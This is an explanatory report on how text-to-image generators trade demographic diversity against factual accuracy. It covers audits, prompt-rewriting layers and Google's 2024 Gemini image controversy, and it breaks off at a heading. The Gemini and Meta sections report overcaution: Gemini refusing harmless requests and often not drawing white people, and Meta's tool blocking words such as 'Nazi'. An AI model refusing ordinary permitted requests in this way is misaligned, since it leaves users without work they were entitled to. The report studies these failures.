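# Representational diversity and factual accuracy in the outputs of generative models

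## What is being traded, and why do developers intervene at all?

Text-to-image generators turn a written request into a picture. When the picture contains people, the generator has to give each of them a skin colour, an apparent sex and an age, even if the user mentioned none of these. Without intervention, most generators produce mostly white people and, for many occupations, mostly men. Developers therefore add steps that vary race and gender, often without showing the user. These steps can also change the race or sex of people for whom both were already known.

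A request for a picture of "a doctor" leaves race and sex unstated, and real doctors vary in both. According to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, a Bloomberg study found women in only 7% of one generator's images of doctors, while women make up 39% of doctors in the US. More variety would improve that set of images. A request for "the signers of the US Declaration of Independence" also leaves race and sex unstated, but all 56 signers were white men, so a picture that includes a Black woman among them is false.

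A request is open if it leaves an attribute of the people unsettled, and constrained if its wording, or the facts it refers to, settles that attribute. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator in ChatGPT, draws the same distinction, calling "a doctor" an under-specified prompt and "the founding fathers" a historically well-specified one. The distinction applies to each attribute separately, so "a female doctor" settles sex but leaves race open. Explicit wording takes precedence over historical fact, and OpenAI expects the model to draw a historically inaccurate founding father if a user explicitly asks for one.

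The target distribution is the mix of groups that somebody wants a set of outputs to show, such as the make-up of the US workforce or equal shares for every group. Demographic factuality is agreement between the people in a picture and the recorded make-up of the group they represent. The term comes from *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to participants in historical events, but it can also apply to occupations and other groups with known statistics. Over-diversification means varying an attribute that was specified by the request or fixed by the facts, as Google's Gemini did with historical figures in February 2024. Under-diversification means showing a narrow range of people when the request allowed a wider one.

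Diversity is a property of a set of outputs. One picture of a white male doctor is unremarkable, but twenty in a row form a pattern. OpenAI therefore ran each of its under-specified prompts 20 times and counted how many prompts produced any variation. Among prompts describing one person, 85% produced more than one apparent race, but only 46% produced more than one apparent sex. A single picture of the signers, by contrast, can be inaccurate. Accuracy about doctors in general also has to be judged across a set, because one portrait can't be compared with a figure of 39%. A generator normally answers one request at a time, with no record of what other users received, so any mix across users has to come from chance within each request.

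Several components process a user's request for a picture. A chat model reads the request and either refuses it or passes it on. A language model may then edit or expand the text, a step called prompt rewriting, and the image model draws the picture from the revised prompt. Filters check the text and any uploaded image beforehand, and the finished picture afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filters that look for policy violations such as sexual or violent content, but it reports no measure of demographic representation. The division of work between components also varies by product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it draws. For this reason, *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, refers to text-to-image "systems" rather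 than models. An outsider who sees only the picture can hardly tell which component made the people in it look as they do.

### What generators draw when left alone

Early audits showed developers how large the skew was. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They classified each face by its similarity to photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. By that measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% of those in the US, and every flight attendant was female, although women held only a slight majority of the real jobs. The researchers call this exaggeration of a real imbalance, to the point where it looks universal, stereotype amplification.

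Luccioni and colleagues generated images of 146 occupations with two versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. To avoid assigning genders to invented faces, they grouped the images by their resemblance to pictures made from prompts containing words such as "woman". In the middle fifth of occupations, where women hold about 47% of US jobs, the woman-associated groups contained 32% and 23% of the images from the two Stable Diffusion versions and 6% of those from DALL·E 2.

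The two audits differ on DALL·E. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and both sexes in its pictures of occupations, and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues found it the most skewed of the three systems they tested, but they used it through a programming interface and could not check whether OpenAI was altering their prompts. They also report OpenAI's finding that filtering explicit images out of DALL·E 2's training data had helped to amplify the bias. The company then had to take further measures to offset the filter's effect.

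Newer commercial models still have strong defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four bare prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people were white. Gemini leaned towards women and OpenAI's model towards men, which suggests that developers' choices matter and that the technology does not produce one fixed skew. In OpenAI's own 2025 tests, 67% of individuals were white, down from 90% for the older DALL·E 3. Those tests used different prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", so the two sets of figures do not show that OpenAI's models got worse, but neither set suggests that the problem has gone away.

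OpenAI says it intervenes because a picture always contains details the user never specified. It wants the model to fill them in "reflecting a relevant range of possibilities" instead of defaulting to the most common demographics every time. Bianchi and colleagues give a weightier reason, citing a long line of psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, predicts discrimination and hostility towards the people stereotyped. They did not test whether generated images have this effect, and their argument rests on the scale at which people now produce such pictures.

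### An audit against the US Census

The most detailed recent comparison with population data is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, November 2026). They had schools and other public institutions in mind, and cite a 2025 finding by Sim and colleagues that exposure to biased AI output measurably increases implicit bias. Their method borrows from US anti-discrimination law, where courts and agencies accept certain neutral facts about a person, such as a surname or neighbourhood, as stand-ins for race when looking for unequal treatment.

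The team wrote 150 requests, one for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, in forms such as "A person from Baltimore" or "A person with the last name Chen". Each continued with the same instruction for a plain, ID-style portrait of one person. The team sent every request 100 times to each of three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each portrait as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and the team compared each group's share with US Census figures for that occupation, place or surname.

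Their yardstick is total variation distance. For a model's shares P and the Census shares Q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences over all groups:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Zero means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. The number has a handy reading: a distance of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 portraits would have to change group before the set matched the Census. The averages in the audit were these:

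| Requests | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Accuracy varied widely around the surname averages. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, names with a distinct national origin, all three models came within 0.1 of the Census. They drew too few Black people for Charles and other surnames with a larger share of Black bearers. Imagen drew far too many white people for "a person from Baltimore", and it underrepresented Black people most for surnames and places where they make up more than 40% of the real population. Its share of Black portraits never reached the Census share for any request where the Census share was above 5%. Across the audit, the classifier labelled only 172 of Imagen's portraits Black, roughly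 one in ninety.

The results for occupations were more mixed. All three models came fairly close for software developers, though Mucher and colleagues observe that few Black and Hispanic people hold those jobs, so a model that rarely draws them in any role will look accurate here. Imagen over-represented white people by 20% across the occupations. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people as chief executives and actors, and too few as nail technicians.

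Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones but was the least accurate when measured against the Census. Part of that gap comes from using US figures as the target. Asian people are a much larger share of the world's population than of the US population, and Mucher and colleagues note that a global target would look more like Stable Diffusion's output. Counting people by race also doesn't measure how varied the portraits within each group are. In all three models, portraits labelled Black resembled one another more than portraits within the other groups did, so a set could contain the right number of Black people and still show much the same face repeatedly.

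These figures have limitations. On a sample of 300 images, the classifier agreed with two human reviewers slightly less well than the reviewers agreed with each other (average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.715 against 0.786). Agreement was poor for the Hispanic category, at 0.463, and errors there affect every distance in the table. The team tested the fast, cheap versions of the models. It also picked its requests from the most common occupations, surnames and places for each racial group. This exposes gaps well but makes the averages a poor guide to everyday use.

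Mucher and colleagues do not set matching the Census as the goal. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and the researchers leave open whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show a more equal mix. Developers, institutions and users disagree on this question.

### When variety and accuracy point the same way

Whatever the answer to that question, a model that exaggerates a real imbalance is inaccurate as well as narrow. Gupta and Brown (2026) measured this for gender in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics. Averaged across occupations, women's share of the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their real share, depending on the version. The gap was largest in the third version, SDXL, so the models did not improve steadily.

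Scientists are the clearest example. Women make up 48% of the US workforce in that category but only 1% to 18% of the images. The category ranges from physicists (about 20% women) to psychologists (about 75%), but even the share for physicists is higher than the share in any version's images. Automatic software labeled the images and matched a human reviewer on 48 of 50, so labeling errors could not produce a gap of 30 points.

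Whether accuracy and variety conflict depends on women's real share of a group and their share of the images. The error is the difference between the two shares, while variety, for two categories, is greatest when women make up half of the images. Women are 48% of scientists but at most 18% of the scientists in the images, so adding women reduces the error and increases variety until their share reaches 48%. Women are 9% of pilots but already made up between 12% and 20% of the pilots in images from three of the four Stable Diffusion versions, so adding more women there would increase variety but reduce accuracy. In social work, women hold 82% of the jobs but appeared in 22% of the images from one version. Adding women improves both measures until they make up half of the images, after which further gains in accuracy reduce variety.

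For the signers of the Declaration, p is zero, so showing any woman among them is an error. A blanket instruction to show more women raises q in all these cases, which makes depictions of the scientists more accurate but those of the signers less so.

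## What does a prompt-rewriting layer do to a request?

A short request usually leaves out most details about the people in it. A prompt-rewriting layer expands the request into a longer description that fills in many of those details.

For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these descriptions. When they asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a family", the revised prompt described five people at a picnic: an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black adolescent girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Each person is a reasonable choice alone, but together they make an unusual family, because the layer varied ancestry person by person without accounting for how the people were related.

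The language model that rewrites the prompt receives the user's text along with standing instructions from the developer, which the user normally doesn't see. The image model then works only from the revised prompt, which includes anything the language model added and lacks anything it dropped.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's technical paper on DALL·E 3 by Betker, Goh and colleagues, includes a set of standing instructions for the language model GPT-4. They tell GPT-4 that it belongs to a team of bots, that a partner will draw whatever it describes, and that it should make short requests "extremely detailed and descriptive" in 15 to 80 words. In a worked example, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest. The instructions never mention race or gender, but the example still specifies the man's colouring. A rewriter can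 therefore determine what people look like even without being asked to diversify them.

The layer's original purpose was to improve picture quality. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long machine-written captions (95% of the total), and image models do worse on text unlike their training text. Betker and colleagues tested the effect on DrawBench, a set of difficult requests, using a version of GPT-4 that can read images to judge each picture against the original request. DALL·E 3 drew 70.4% of the requests correctly from the short originals and 81.0% from GPT-4's expanded versions. A developer who removes the layer therefore loses some accuracy in following requests.

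### How OpenAI came to vary people by rewriting

OpenAI began automatically varying the people in its images in July 2022, before it had a prompt-rewriting layer. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a "system level" technique meant to reflect the world's population more accurately when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't report how often users said this before the change, so the ratio doesn't show how varied the images became.

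OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the technique either. NBC News' 2022 story *No quick fix* reported that people testing DALL·E 2 suspected it was adding words to their prompts. One tester said the rumoured method was to add "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian", at random.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions so that it rewrote prompts to describe more diverse people. ChatGPT was meant to add such details only to prompts that left them out, which OpenAI calls "ungrounded".

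OpenAI scored six versions of this set-up on how closely the rewrites matched its intended behaviour. Some versions passed the text through a second language model after ChatGPT. The scores have no meaning except in comparison with each other:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
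| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, which became the first widely used diversity rewriter. Tuning the instructions had gained about 3 points. A second rewrite would have gained another 11 to 13, but OpenAI left it out, citing speed, performance and user experience.

OpenAI also published some of the rewriter's failures. The main one, which it called over-grounding, was adding details where none were needed. In a scene about tiny potato kings, the rewriter placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed the park as well as the man. An ancestry word describing one person can also affect how the image model draws another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the model tended to draw the violinist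 beside him as Asian too, though "African" had no such effect.

ChatGPT's rewriting also removed the names of public figures, which bears on factual accuracy. In OpenAI's examples, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey", and Kim Jong-un became "a political leader". Nelson Mandela became a well-respected elderly Black politician, which kept his race. A public figure's name determines the race and sex of the person to be shown. Once the name is gone, the request no longer specifies them unless the new description states them, so any later step that varies unspecified people can change them.

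### What OpenAI and Google document now

OpenAI's current developer guide, *Image generation*, describes two ways to use the company's GPT Image 2.5 models. A developer can send a prompt straight to an image model or to a general language model that calls the image model as a tool. In the second case, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", where either animal could have the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly.

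Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* similarly describes a language model that adds detail to requests for Imagen, an image model Google sold to businesses, to improve the pictures. Google turned the rewriter on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, and warned that turning it off could harm image quality and make pictures match the request less closely. Each picture could get its own rewrite. Google's sample request for two paintings of a raccoon in a top hat returned two different descriptions, one with a tuxedo and one with a black-jacketed suit. A rewriter can vary the people in pictures in the same way, because each new description can specify different people.

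Google told developers in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. Its *Nano Banana image generation* describes image generation in the replacements as native to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. When one model both reads the request and makes the picture, a developer may have no separate rewriting service to switch off.

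Both companies' guides present rewriting as a way to get better pictures, and neither company's example contains a person. A developer who reads the guides learns that the prompt will change, but not how the rewriting instructions treat race or sex.

### Why a random rule breaks constrained requests

Suppose a developer tells the rewriter to add a random gender and ancestry whenever a person appears. Written as a program, the rule would look like this:

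```
for each person in the request:
    gender   = random choice from (woman, man)
    ancestry = random choice from (Black, East Asian, South Asian, white)
    add gender and ancestry to the description
send the description to the image model
```

The rule works as intended for "a doctor", but it adds "man" to "a female doctor" half the time. If the request is for the signers of the Declaration of Independence, each figure has a 1 in 2 chance of being a man and a 1 in 4 chance of being white, so a 1 in 8 chance of being both. The chance that a picture of five signers shows only white men is (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768. Changing the odds doesn't solve the problem, because odds that suit the signers would make every doctor a white man.

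A check on the wording helps with some requests:

```
    if the request states no gender:    add a random gender
    if the request states no ancestry:  add a random ancestry
```

Now "a female doctor" stays female. The request for the signers still goes wrong, because it mentions neither race nor sex. The condition OpenAI announced in 2022 likewise applies when a prompt "does not specify race or gender", with no stated exception for cases where the historical facts are settled. The program also needs to check whether the facts behind the request fix the attribute, and it can't do that from the wording alone. A language model may have the historical knowledge, and a later section covers rewriters that use it, but the instructions have to include the check. In February 2024, Gemini varied people without this check and produced historically inaccurate pictures.

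### Other places to intervene

Developers can also change who appears in a picture after the text stage, or before anyone types a request.

Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Guidance pushes each step towards or away from some property. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FairDiffusion that pushes towards terms such as "female" without changing the prompt. OpenAI used guidance in DALL·E 3 to avoid sexually suggestive images. If a filter flagged an image, the system generated it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the filter.

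An image model first converts the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, which encode its meaning. The embedding for "doctor" may be closer to the one for "man" than to the one for "woman". In an approach known as fair mapping, a developer trains a small extra component to shift the embeddings before the model generates the image. The prompt's wording stays the same, so there is no edited text to read.

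In fine-tuning, the developer trains the image model further to change its defaults. Friedrich and colleagues cite a method by Shen and others that penalises the model when the mix of people in its images departs from a target distribution. The change applies to every later request without any extra step.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data amplified the model's bias, sometimes leading it to generate more men and fewer women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images, partly because they had removed so many pictures of women.

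None of these methods avoids the problem with the signers. Friedrich and colleagues write that guidance and fine-tuning both tend to over-diversify when a prompt calls for particular people. They also built a deliberately simple version of guidance that picked a gender and race at random whatever the prompt said, and it has the same flaw as the first program above. Rewriting does have practical advantages. A developer can change the instructions in an afternoon without retraining anything, and a person can check the rewritten prompt for mistakes.

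### An audit of the rewriting layer

In an audit published in September 2026, Urman and colleagues examined both the revised prompts and the finished pictures to study how the layer portrays countries and cultures. They didn't measure the mix of races or sexes, so their results don't show how well any system diversifies the people it depicts.

The team wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday matters, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas including housing, work, politics and religion. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, so "a living room" became "a living room in Italy", in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. The 31 pairings of language and place, across 15 languages, plus the English originals made 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

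They sent all of these to three commercial systems: DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They could study only systems that return the revised prompt. For GPT Image 1.5 they could choose the rewriter, and they used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. After refusals, they had between 8,808 and 8,960 revised prompts from each system.

#### Markedness

The first measure is the Contextual Markedness Score. Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as the default and don't bother to name it. The score measures how far a revised prompt moves from the default when the request mentions a place:

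CMS(p, m, c) = 1 − cos( e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c) )

Here p is the prompt, m the system and c the place and language. The function e turns a revised prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and ∅ marks the version with no place. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means naming the place did not change the meaning. The team averaged the score over all prompts for each place.

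The United States scored lowest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, with countries in the Middle East and North Africa close behind. So a request that names no country gets a description close to the one for the United States.

Urman and colleagues point out that a high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Ohio. For most places, the comparison also changes two things at once, adding a country to the prompt and switching its language. Only the American, British, Australian and one of the two Indian sets stay in English, which may account for part of the gap between the first two and the rest.

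#### Flattening

The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, looks for a small stock of national words that the rewriter inserts whatever the topic. The team listed the words that each rewrite had added, leaving out place names and common function words. They then scored each word by TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words frequent in one collection and rare in the others. Two shares follow from this:

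Prev(m, c) = distinctive words ÷ all different words added

Spread(m, c) = prompts that gained at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

CFS(m, c) = ½ [ Prev(m, c) + Spread(m, c) ]

A word counts as distinctive in the first formula if its TF-IDF score is in the top quarter for that system.

Finland, with prompts in Swedish, had the highest score, 0.55 in GPT Image. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. In these places only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. Snow, chalets and the Alps appeared in requests on nearly every subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

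Urman and colleagues define flattening as high prevalence together with high spread. They score it with an ordinary average, which doesn't penalise places that have only one of the two, although they say they chose it for that purpose. A place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 scores 0.55, the same as a place with 0.55 on both. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would lower the first score to 0.42. Switzerland and Finland lead the ranking almost entirely because of spread, which is easier to interpret because it measures how often the clichés appear.

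#### What the rewriters added

The rewritten prompts are more informative than the scores. Given an Arabic request for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL·E 3's rewriter described a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. The rewritten prompt for an Australian opposition politician included the Sydney Opera House and a koala. GPT Image's rewriter placed a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings.

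"Pyramid" was the most distinctive addition for Egypt in all three systems. DALL·E 3's list also had "sphinx" and "papyrus", and GPT Image's had "pharaonic". Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriters reduce modern Egypt to the age of the pharaohs. That fits DALL·E 3 best, since Imagen's list also included koshary, a popular street dish, and feluccas, sailing boats still used on the Nile. One picture of a runner near the pyramids is plausible, but the error appears across a set of pictures, which repeatedly show ancient monuments nobody asked for in a country of modern cities.

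#### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

Stereotyped text and stereotyped pictures might occur together only because both models learned from similar material. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, the team gave GPT Image's original and revised prompts to two openly available image models without rewriters, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept all other settings the same. Another model then described each picture, and the team compared the descriptions. This test covered only the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with the versions that named no place.

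Certain words became much more common in the descriptions when the image model worked from the revised prompt:

| Word in the description | Place | Image model | From original prompt | From revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| union (as in Union Jack) | UK | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| union (as in Union Jack) | UK | SDXL | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| rain | UK | Flux | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| desert | Australia | Flux | 0.0% | 14.3% |
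| desert | Australia | SDXL | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| kurta (a long shirt) | India | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| suburban | US | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |

For each image model, 13 to 15 words became significantly more frequent when the prompts were rewritten, and only one or two became less frequent. Since each comparison used the same image model, the rewriting must have caused the difference. For India, both image models produced markers such as bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, so the rewriter was only partly responsible. It added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

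Both scores also rose when the team applied them to the picture descriptions. Markedness increased for all four countries in Flux and for every country except India in SDXL. But in Flux it increased most for the United States, where the rewriter added little country-specific detail, so part of the rise probably comes from extra detail of any kind. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. These averages can't be compared with the earlier scores, because the team appears to have summed prevalence and spread here instead of averaging them. Some values exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The increases within each model are still valid, and the UK's were the largest, at 34% and 52%.

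Four English-speaking countries provide limited evidence, particularly as the striking cases in the text were Finland, Switzerland and Egypt, so the team added a test on Switzerland. They compared pictures from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from GPT Image's rewrites of those English prompts. Changing the language brought in miscellaneous words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting brought in "lederhosen" and "fondue". This supports the same conclusion for Switzerland, but nobody has run the test on Egypt. All the rewrites in both tests came from one small model, and the team checked the machine-written picture descriptions only informally, on 150 images.

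The audit wasn't about race, but its word lists show signs of the kind of rewriting OpenAI described in 2023. For China, DALL·E 3's most distinctive additions were the ethnic group names "Han", "Uighur", "Hui" and "Zhuang", with "Manchu" and "Tibetan" further down. Its list for Cameroon included "Fulani" and "Bantu". The top ten words for China from Imagen and GPT Image included no ethnic groups. DALL·E 3's rewriter seems to have been varying ancestry within countries as well as between them, but Urman and colleagues didn't count how often it did so or check whether the people it described fitted the request.

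## What went wrong with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024?

By 22 February 2024, three weeks after Google's chatbot gained the ability to generate images, Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people. Users had shared its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniform, Black founders of the United States and a female pope. Google's *Release notes* date the image feature to 1 February, when the chatbot was still called Bard. It was renamed Gemini a week later.

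Gemini made the pictures with Imagen 2, which Google named in both its launch announcement, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, and the explanation it published after the pause. Imagen 3 reached Gemini only in August 2024, along with the repaired feature.

### From the first complaints to the pause

The post that started the controversy showed what Gemini drew when a user asked for Australian, American, British and German women, rather than historical figures. All four requests produced women with darker skin, as Schoon reported in *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation*. The requests didn't specify the women's appearance, and Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, pointed out that the pictures weren't incorrect. Each picture was plausible on its own, but darker skin in all four results hints at a target distribution far from the population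 of any of these countries, although one user's screenshots aren't enough to measure how far.

The historical pictures were plainly wrong. On 20 February, another user posted Gemini's pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) includes that post. A post from 21 February, reproduced in Reason's *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* (2024), collected Gemini's pictures of the US founders, Vikings and the Pope.

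That afternoon Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" (AllSides, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, 2024). Krawczyk wrote that Google would keep reflecting its "global user base" for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the feature further for historical contexts. The pause came the next day (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

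Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini made these mistakes. The Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, could not verify which prompts had produced the images in circulation. Gemini also didn't make the mistakes consistently. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, which Robertson published on 21 February, reports that a request for the Founding Fathers produced groups of almost entirely white men. A rule that picked each figure's race and sex at random would almost never produce such a picture, so either Gemini's method was less crude or Google had already begun to change it.

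### The two causes Google named

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on 23 February 2024. Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and had begun refusing harmless requests.

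The faulty tuning caused over-diversification, in which Gemini accepted a request but drew the wrong people. Gemini applied a rule that suited requests such as "football players" to requests where the rule should have been off. Raghavan wanted exemptions for requests that specify the kind of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and for requests about people in a particular cultural or historical setting.

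If a system screens requests for safety too strictly, it refuses harmless ones as well as harmful ones. Raghavan wrote that Gemini had, "over time", come to treat "very anodyne prompts as sensitive", but he did not say what had changed.

A developer has to repair these faults separately. Exempting historical subjects from the diversity rule would put the right people in a picture of the founders, but a user asking for a white veterinarian might still get a refusal. Relaxing the refusals would let more requests through, but the diversity rule would still make some of the resulting pictures inaccurate. A tester can measure over-caution by sending harmless requests and counting how many go unanswered, but finding over-diversification requires somebody to look at each picture and know whom it should show.

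Gemini often failed to fulfil requests for images of white people, as NPR reported in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), and it added people of other races to scenes where they didn't belong. Users saw both faults in the same product, which made them look like one policy. One user quoted by Morris found that asking for more historically accurate founders made the results less accurate. That would make sense if the diversity rule was applied anew to every request without regard to history, but this is only one user's account.

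### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Google confirmed that it had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and that it had not made exceptions for requests where a range was inappropriate. It did not say how the tuning worked, and "tuning" could mean either further training of a model or changes to written instructions. The common explanation, that Gemini followed hidden instructions to rewrite users' requests before passing them to an image generator, comes from outside Google.

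Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presents that account as fact and attributes even the refusals to rewriting, whereas Raghavan treats the refusals as a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) is more careful. It says a set of core instructions "likely act as a diversity filter", but notes that Google had not confirmed this.

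A Tom's Guide reporter asked ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, for people from medieval England and got historically accurate pictures. The reporter doesn't say how many prompts or pictures the test included, and ImageFX may have had its own settings. Still, since the same image model drew medieval England correctly outside Gemini, the fault probably lay in something Gemini added. Raghavan's post is consistent with this, since it describes the Gemini app as a product separate from Google's underlying models. The test doesn't show whether the added layer rewrote text.

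### Testing, and the return of people

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "We definitely messed up on the image generation" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 4 March. But Google's launch announcement had described extensive adversarial testing and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad results.

Both statements can be true if the testers were looking for other problems. According to the announcement, this work targeted harmful and problematic content, and a picture of a Black Viking would pass a check for violence or nudity. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), summarising an investigation by the magazine WIRED, describes some of what the testers found. A former employee said that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. Staff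 asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether. A developer who responds to a racist stereotype like this one by varying people more widely will make the opposite mistake more likely unless somebody also tests for it.

Brin said in the same remarks that Gemini should already be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered, but did not say what they were. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told staff on 27 February that some responses had "shown bias", and promised better evaluations and launch procedures. NPR reported that Pichai expected to relaunch the service in the coming weeks.

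Google announced on 28 August 2024, six months after pausing the feature, that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, as Axios reported that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the feature would reach paying subscribers and business customers first, in English, over the following days. It ran on Imagen 3 and would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, or excessively violent, gory or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and carried out more red teaming, but the announcement gives no error rate for historical pictures and no refusal rate.

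Free users had to wait longer. In *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, Li found that the feature worked on only some free accounts. Ryan (2025) dates that expansion to February 2025, a year after the pause.

### Adobe and Meta made the same mistakes

Meta's image generator, Imagine, was still making similar pictures a week after Google's pause. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Imagine drew diverse groups of founding fathers and, when asked for a group of popes, Black popes. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. The football result is a different kind of error from the rest because the request leaves some room for variety, but showing only women provides no variety in sex and is far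 from the make-up of the profession.

Meta's tool also blocked several words, including "Nazi" and "slave", and would not respond to "pope" on its own. Blocking words prevents some false pictures, but not reliably, since "a group of popes" still worked. It also stops legitimate requests, such as a history teacher's.

In March 2024, Albergotti, in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tested Adobe's image generator, Firefly, with prompts like those that had led to Gemini's errors. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, Firefly drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. That request needed no historical knowledge, because it specified race and sex. An Adobe customer had complained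 of the same problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini episode.

Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events", and conceded that the images were off base. This defence partly applies to the soldiers, but not to the comic-book character.

### Failures in the opposite direction

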